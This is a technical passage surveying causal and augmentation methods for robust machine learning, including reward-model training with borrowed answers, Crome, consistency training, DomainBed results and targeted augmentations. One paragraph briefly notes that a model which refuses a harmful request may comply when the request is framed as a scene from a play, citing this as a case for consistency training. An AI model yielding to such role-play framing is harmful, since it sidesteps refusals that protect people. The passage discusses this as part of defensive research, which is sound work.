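An answer about baking bread might be compared with a longer one about tax returns. The bread answer wins if the prompt is about bread, and the tax answer wins if the prompt is about tax. Random borrowing makes both pairs equally likely, so length, bold type and any other property of the answers alone cannot predict the winner. As with the edited film reviews, this method doesn't require a list of the spurious features.

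Liu and colleagues began with 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which people had chosen the longer answer. They generated many new pairs, took a random half, and kept those on which an ordinary reward model was either clearly wrong or uncertain. This gave 2.4 million pairs in total. The table compares the two reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

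| Category | Ordinary reward model | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

They also used each reward model to train a language model. The one trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4, its win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but after an adjustment for length it rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Judges therefore preferred the new answers slightly more often, and the rest of the gain comes from the adjustment, which favours shorter answers. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% on the adjusted measure and did slightly better than the new method on another benchmark, so much of the benefit may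 come from correcting for length alone.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a feature other than length by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. Both reward models then chose the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. The model trained with borrowed answers chose answers with the phrase less often. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, also found the augmentation effective.

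No person labels the new pairs, so whether their labels are correct depends on the two rules. The first rule assumes that even a rejected answer suits its own prompt better than a borrowed one, which is doubtful for harmful requests. If the rejected answer explains how to build a weapon and the borrowed answer is a polite refusal, people would prefer the refusal, but the rule labels the explanation as better. Such cases cannot have dominated, because accuracy on safety rose.

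The second rule treats everything that one can judge without the prompt as irrelevant. That includes length, but also clear writing and valid arithmetic. If one borrowed answer contains a correct calculation and the other a mistake, they still tie under the rule. This may have contributed to the lower accuracy on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that superficial cues affect mathematics and code less, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a loss of four points.

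### Rewriting one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses both edits that change the label and pairs that should tie. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while leaving the rest unchanged. After a verification step, the better version becomes the preferred answer.

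These rewrites have the same weakness as hand edits. An answer with more facts is usually longer, so a reward model trained on these pairs learns to prefer length as well as accuracy. Crome therefore reuses each pair with an unrelated question and labels it a tie, since neither answer is relevant. The reward model can fit both labels only if it rewards the added facts when they are relevant to the question and does not reward length itself. Crome does the same with the original answer pairs, which covers features that the rewriting does not affect.

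Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% over standard methods, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's judgements stay the same when text is reworded without changing its meaning. The gain on reasoning fits the idea that borrowed answers alone make a reward model too invariant, since Crome adds pairs in which a change in quality must change the model's judgement. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

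Crome does not require the spurious features to be known, but it relies heavily on a language model to identify the causal ones. If that model lists confident wording as a sign of quality, the rewrites will train the reward model to prefer confident wording as if it were a causal feature.

Both methods also keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or disagrees with the assigned label, which can concentrate wrong labels. Suppose 2% of the assigned labels are wrong and the ordinary model judges 90% of all pairs correctly. It then disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels (1.8% of all pairs) and 10% of the correct ones (9.8% of all pairs). If the developer keeps only the disagreements, about 16% of the remaining labels are wrong. Checking random pairs before the selection would not reveal this, so people should inspect the pairs used in training.

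### Irrelevant changes to a prompt

A language model's answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that should not matter. A user who adds "I think the answer is B" may get B from a model that would otherwise have answered C. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user presents the request as a scene from a play. Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues studied for language models in 2025, applies the idea of a consistency penalty to such cases. In the simplest form, the developer records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the irrelevant text is added.

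The method needs no human labels because the model's own answer to the plain question serves as the target, but this means that a perfectly consistent model repeats its original mistakes. If a model answers 80% of plain questions correctly and 60% of those with a misleading hint, perfect consistency with the plain answers gives 80% on both, with the same 20% wrong.

Here the person who writes the additions has to judge that they are irrelevant, which is harder than it looks. The user's guess should not change the answer to a sum. But if a user asks about the dose of a medicine and adds that the patient is a child, the right answer changes. "I am a nurse" is an intermediate case, because it may change how much detail is useful without changing the facts. A developer who trains for consistency across all three would make the model ignore the patient's age as well as the user's guess.

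## When causal knowledge lowers prediction error

Even when a transformation preserves every label, training a model to be invariant to it can leave the model's error unchanged or raise it. For example, a classifier that ignores the ground loses accuracy if cows in the new data still usually stand on grass. How much knowing the invariance helps depends on what ERM would have learned without it and on how the new data differ from the training data.

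### Plain ERM on DomainBed

Methods such as IRM try to find useful invariances by comparing several training domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how well this works on domains not used in training. Earlier results were hard to compare because papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. The paper introduced DomainBed, a test bed that gives every algorithm the same network, the same number of random settings to try and the same rules for choosing among them. Each algorithm trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the one left out.

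The first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, and ERM did as well as the best published methods. For the 2021 version, they trained 58,000 networks with fourteen algorithms, none of which beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. On PACS, ERM reached 85.5% and IRM 83.5%, according to figures reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across domains, reached 86.2%.

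We can learn little about augmentation from this result, because the "plain" ERM already used it. On every dataset except the two made from handwritten digits, all the algorithms trained on random crops, flips and colour changes. They all started with the same hand-picked invariances, so the benchmark measured only what they gained by inferring more from the domains. A near tie was also likely because many of the algorithms become ERM when their penalty is zero. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Choosing settings using images from the test domain, which a developer would not have, raised ERM's accuracy by 2.3 points.

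ERM remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. Some newer methods show gains. In the PACS results of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM has 83.8%, IRM 81.1% and the best method, SAGM, 86.4%, with a margin of error of about one point for ERM and SAGM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its causal method gained between 2 and 4 points on three datasets when the network's features were frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested on PACS photographs, the causal method reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four PACS domains, so this test leaves little room for differences.

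*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains why empirical risk minimization (ERM) and invariant risk minimization (IRM) so often perform similarly. If the probability of each label given the whole input is the same in every domain, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the data grow, and neither reliably needs fewer examples. If the features include a confounder or an effect of the label, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can come close to the invariant predictor given enough domains. In tests on four versions of Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM performed similarly on the one where only the selection of images linked colour to the label, and IRM did much better on the other three. The paper also points out that many datasets labelled by people may contain no effects of the label, because the annotator reads the label off the image.

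Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the standard image benchmarks, where one classifier can be right in every domain. A sketch of a horse and a photograph of a horse have the same label, so a flexible model trained on the pooled data can fit both. When the same input has different labels in different domains, no single rule can be best in all of them. In the earlier example of book and electronics reviews, with equally many of each, a single rule for all detailed reviews has an error of at least 40%. A model that also uses the product category predicts "helpful" for books and "unhelpful" for electronics, with an average error of 30%. Knowing how the domains differ lowers the error here, and a method that discards this knowledge to find an invariant rule cannot reach 30%.

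### Augmentation when a hidden cause links input and label

In the case where ERM stays biased, augmentation can help without several domains. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, assume that

Y = f(X) + ξ

where the features X may be correlated with the remainder ξ because a hidden confounder influences both. The allowed transformations leave f(X) unchanged. A small example shows what they achieve:

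Y = X₁ + C

X₂ = C + N

X₁, C and N are independent and have variance 1. The learner observes X₁ and X₂ but not the confounder C. Since X₂ does not affect Y, f(X) is X₁ and ξ is C. But X₂ is correlated with C, so ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.5. Adding random noise with variance s to X₂ in the training data, while keeping the values of Y, changes the best weight on X₂ to 1/(2 + s) and leaves the weight on X₁ at 1.

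| Variance of the added noise | Weight on X₂ | Error when X₂ is set independently | Error on the original distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

The third column is for an intervention that draws X₂ at random with its usual variance of 2, regardless of C. For a weight of b, the error is 1 + 2b² under this intervention and (1 − b)² + b² on the original distribution.

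Akbar and colleagues interpret the augmentation as a soft intervention, which changes how a variable gets its value without cutting it off from its causes. If the noise had entered while X₂ was being generated, before it was recorded, Y would have been the same, because X₂ does not affect Y. The dataset would therefore have had the same distribution as the augmented data. The argument requires only that the transformation preserve the label, so the developer does not have to know the confounder or draw a causal graph.

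The measure of success is the causal excess risk, which is a predictor's risk when someone sets all the features independently of ξ, minus the risk of the true function f under the same conditions. In the example, f has a risk of 1, so the causal excess risk falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.02.

Their theorem covers linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, S that of the added noise, and c the covariance between the features and ξ. The fitted coefficients then differ from the causal ones by

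without augmentation: Σ⁻¹c

with augmentation: (Σ + S)⁻¹c

By the theorem, augmentation never raises the causal excess risk, and lowers it only if the noise acts along spurious directions. In the calculation, the spurious directions are those in which ERM's coefficients are wrong. Noise helps exactly when it disturbs one of them, so adding noise to a feature that ERM correctly ignores has no effect.

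Akbar and colleagues instead state the condition in terms of whether the noise is perpendicular to c. The two versions agree in the example above but can differ when features are correlated. Suppose Y = X₁ + C, X₁ = C + N and X₂ = N. X₂ is unrelated to the confounder, so by their condition noise on X₂ should not help. But ERM uses X₂ to remove N from X₁, and predicts Y perfectly as 2X₁ − X₂. With very strong noise on X₂, ERM predicts 1.5X₁ instead, which halves the causal excess risk from 1 to 0.5. No label-preserving augmentation can remove the other half, because X₁ is confounded and changing it would change Y.

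The theorem also assumes that an intervention affects all the features at once. Suppose X₂ equals the confounder, so that X₁ = C + N, X₂ = C and Y = X₁ + C. ERM predicts Y perfectly as X₁ + X₂, which gives the correct effect of X₁. Adding strong noise to X₂ again produces the model 1.5·X₁. This lowers the causal excess risk from 1 to 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. But if only X₁ changes in the new data and X₂ still equals C, ERM's error stays at 0 and the augmented model's error is 1.5. Akbar and colleagues advise using label-preserving augmentation generously because it should do no worse than ERM. This advice is sound for the causal excess risk, but not for every change in the data or for data that do not change.

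The right amount of noise therefore depends on how often the developer expects the correlation to break. In the first example, suppose a share p of future cases have an independent X₂ and the rest resemble the training data. The average error is lowest when the weight on X₂ is (1 − p)/2, which corresponds to noise with variance 2p/(1 − p). This variance is 2 if half of the future cases break the correlation and 8 if 80% do. The causal predictor, which ignores X₂, is the best choice only if the correlation always breaks. It beats plain ERM only if the correlation breaks in more than half of the cases.

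### Borrowing a method from econometrics

Economists who cannot run an experiment often look for an instrumental variable, something that changes X, affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the confounder. A lottery for places on a training course is an example, because it changes who attends without depending on ambition or family background. Comparing the later earnings of lottery winners and losers helps isolate the effect of the course.

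The random noise in augmentation, G, resembles such a lottery. It changes X, and it is unrelated to the confounder because a program draws it. But it has no effect on Y at all, so it cannot reveal how strongly X affects Y. It indicates only that the model's average output should not vary with G. Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like" and combine the two sources of information:

minimise E[(Y − E[h(GX) given G])²] + α·E[(Y − h(GX))²]

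Here GX denotes the augmented features. The first term penalises outputs that follow the noise, and the second is the ordinary loss on augmented data. In the two-feature example, the resulting weight on X₂ is

1/(2 + s(1 + 1/α))

so the method acts like ordinary augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. With α = 1/3, noise of variance 2 has the effect of noise of variance 8. Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for their linear model, in which the estimator is optimal against the worst transformation in an enlarged set. (It is a form of worst-case training with one transformation for the whole dataset.) If a developer can simply add stronger noise, the benefit in this example is the same. The estimator is more useful when stronger transformations would make the copies unrealistic.

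In the simulations, ERM's error grew with the strength of the confounding, augmentation reduced it, and the new estimator reduced it further. The conditions were very favourable. With 32 features, the noise covered all 31 directions that do not affect the outcome, so the true coefficients could point in only one direction and the learner had to estimate little more than the size of the effect. With 2,048 samples, moderate values of α worked best, although in theory smaller values are always better with unlimited data.

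The second experiment used a physical device in which a screen shows images of 3 by 3 pixels and a sensor measures the light. A hidden controller sets two lamps, one shining on the camera that records the image and the other on the sensor. Augmentation with random noise brought the estimates closer to the true relationship, and the new estimator did better than any other method tested. It is less clear that the theory explains these results. Noise on the pixels is not strictly label-preserving, since brighter pixels give a higher reading. The noise also had one tenth of the pixels' covariance. In a linear regression, such noise shrinks every coefficient by 9%, which is ordinary regularisation and does not target the confounded direction. Most of the fitted models were quadratic, and the effect on those is more complicated.

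On Colored MNIST, the researchers made small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation alone did much better than ERM, and one version of the new estimator had the best overall result in a comparison that included IRM and RICE. In all three experiments, the augmented datasets were no larger than the originals, so the gains did not come from extra training examples.

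### A few labels from the new domain

A developer who can label a few examples from the new domain can use them to estimate how it differs from the old one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with many labelled examples from a source domain and a few from a target domain. The causal knowledge is a list of feature sets, each of which might have the same relationship to the label in both domains. The learner fits one model per set on the source data, then uses the target labels to choose a model.

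Their running example is based on skin cancer. X₁ and X₂ are causes of the disease score Y, and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the target population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of size t. X₃ might be a symptom that looks different on different skin tones, and X₄ a symptom that looks the same on all of them. The table gives each model's squared error in the target population after training on unlimited source data.

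| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| X₁ only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 27 |

The model that uses only the causes is robust, but adding the stable symptom halves its error without making it less robust. For shifts below about 1.2, the model with all four features is the most accurate, even though it uses a symptom whose mechanism has changed. Its error is 1/3 + t²/9, where t is the size of the shift, because it gives the shifted symptom a weight of one third and so its prediction moves by t/3.

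The last row shows how comparing source domains can mislead. Suppose two source domains differ only in X₁. Every feature set that includes X₁ then passes the invariance test of Peters and colleagues. Their method returns only the features that all passing sets share, which here is X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause of Y, but a model that uses only X₁ fails in the target population because X₂ has shifted. IRM does no better, since it returns the all-feature model.

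The central quantity in the theory is the risk margin Δ, the difference between a candidate's target risk and that of the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues describe a procedure that first fits a regression on half of the target labels alone and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from the regression's. If no candidates survive, it returns the target-only regression. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the labels to combine the survivors into a weighted average, discards those far from the average, and repeats the averaging and discarding until nothing changes.

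With d features, n target labels and K surviving candidates, they prove an upper bound on the excess target risk. If source data are plentiful and the best candidate is nearly perfect, the bound is, up to constants, the smaller of

d/n and (log K)/n

The first is the rate for learning from the target labels alone, so the procedure never does much worse than ignoring the source. The second replaces the number of features with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Take 20 features and 100 target labels, and ignore the constants. The target-only rate is 0.2. With two surviving candidates the second rate is 0.007, but with all 2²⁰ feature sets still in play it is 0.14, hardly an improvement. Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list. (The guarantee also requires a minimum number of target labels, somewhat more than the number of features.)

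If the margins are large enough, the procedure finds the best candidate and the second term disappears. For two candidates this takes about 1/Δ target labels. The general guarantee for the obvious method, picking the candidate with the lowest average error on those labels, requires about 1/Δ². With a margin of 0.1, that is 100 labels instead of 10, again ignoring constants.

Matching lower bounds show that no method can avoid this requirement, even with unlimited source data. With fewer than about 1/Δ target labels, any method that must choose between two candidates will, for some pair of domains, choose the worse one with a probability that does not shrink to zero. A method that may return any predictor still has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with such a probability. However, candidates that are hard to tell apart have nearly the same risk, so choosing the wrong one increases the risk only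 slightly.

Large shifts favour causal knowledge. In linear models where a shift of size t adds to some of the variables, the risk of an invariant feature set stays the same, while the risk of almost any other set grows in proportion to t². At t = 5, the risk margin between the all-feature model and the one with the stable symptom is 2.6, and a few target labels are enough to detect it. At t = 1.3, the margin is only 0.02. Bad candidates are therefore hardest to detect when the shift is moderate. This happened in the simulations. With four target labels and a moderate shift, the selection procedure did worse than the invariant model, and it did worse still as the list of candidates grew. With eight labels, the problem was much smaller. For large shifts, the procedure found the model with the stable symptom even when its list contained every possible feature set.

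The advantage of using the invariance also lasts only until the developer has enough labels from the target population. The model with the stable symptom has an excess risk of 1/6, because the best predictor for the target population has a risk of 1/3. Ignoring constants, a regression on four features, trained only on target labels, should have an excess risk below 1/6 after roughly 24 labels.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on recordings from a tunnel fitted with lights and sensors, and on the activity of ten genes in human cells. No feature set passed the invariance test in the gene data, so they used all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes. Using every subset adds no causal knowledge, so any gain on the gene data must come from how the procedure selects models.

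### Augmentations that keep useful clues

Habitat in camera trap photographs is similar to the stable symptom. The background of a photograph shows accidental details, such as the number of trees, but also whether the camera stands in a savanna or a rainforest. Habitat is not part of the animal, yet it is a reliable clue to the species, because wild elephants do not live in Guatemala. It helps most when the animal is blurred or half hidden. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes augmentations that randomise the accidental details and keep the habitat.

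Features differ in whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label across all domains. A generic augmentation, such as a flip, changes features that neither vary between domains nor help to predict the label. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises every feature that varies between domains, including useful ones such as an animal's habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises only those that don't help to predict the label across all domains.

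In their linear model, each domain has its own hidden attributes, some of which influence the label. With only a few domains, the useless attributes happen to correlate with the useful ones. A model can learn, for instance, that the camera with three trees is the one in the savanna. More photographs from the same cameras do not help, because the number of cameras stays the same. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of domain features, and B the excess risk of a model that ignores all domain features. With unlimited examples from each domain, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk on new domains is

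without augmentation, or with a generic one: at least B(1 − D/p), for D < p

with a domain-invariant augmentation: exactly B

with a targeted augmentation: at most of order B(log D)/D, once D is large enough

The last bound depends on the number of useful domain features rather than the total number of domain features. The simulations had 5 useful features and 500 useless ones, and examples varied much more between domains than within them. With 250 training domains, the theorems guarantee that the excess risk is at least 50% of B without augmentation and at most 3.4% of B with targeted augmentation.

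These results concern the average error over new domains drawn in the same way as the training domains. The worst-domain theorems of Wang and colleagues favour a model that ignores the habitat, because the correlation between habitat and species is reversed in some conceivable domain. If new cameras will go up in the same kinds of places as the old ones, ignoring the habitat lowers accuracy to protect against a reversal that won't happen.

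Gao and colleagues tested targeted augmentations on three datasets. For wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For birdsong from nine training microphones, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region and varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings. The table shows macro F1 scores on new cameras and microphones. Macro F1 penalizes both missed animals and false alarms, and gives every species equal weight.

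| Training | Wildlife | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best of the existing methods | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Pasting onto a background with a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether they keep the habitat, which added 1.8 points for wildlife and 4.1 for birdsong. Most of the improvement over no augmentation came from changing the background at all. Even pasting without regard to habitat beat every existing method, although the linear theory suggests that an augmentation that removes the habitat should do worse. One possible reason is that real datasets have few examples of many species. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with less data, domain-invariant augmentation did beat both plain training and generic augmentation when there were few domains.

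The matching rule works less well for rare species. If only one camera has recorded a species, every copy keeps a background from that camera, so the model can still identify the species by the trees.

The largest gain was on microscope images of lymph tissue, where the task is to detect tumours and the training data come from three hospitals. Hospitals stain their samples in slightly different colours, and in the training data these colours correlate with the presence of a tumour. Randomly varying the stain colours raised accuracy at new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best existing method. This augmentation uses a colour model chosen to preserve the shapes of the cells, which do indicate tumours. Generic augmentations that mix pieces of different images distort these shapes, and they lowered accuracy.

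The gains were smaller for CLIP, a much larger model already trained on images and their captions. Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning raised its macro F1 on new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5% and its accuracy at new hospitals from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without the augmentation, CLIP outperformed the smaller networks with it on both tasks.
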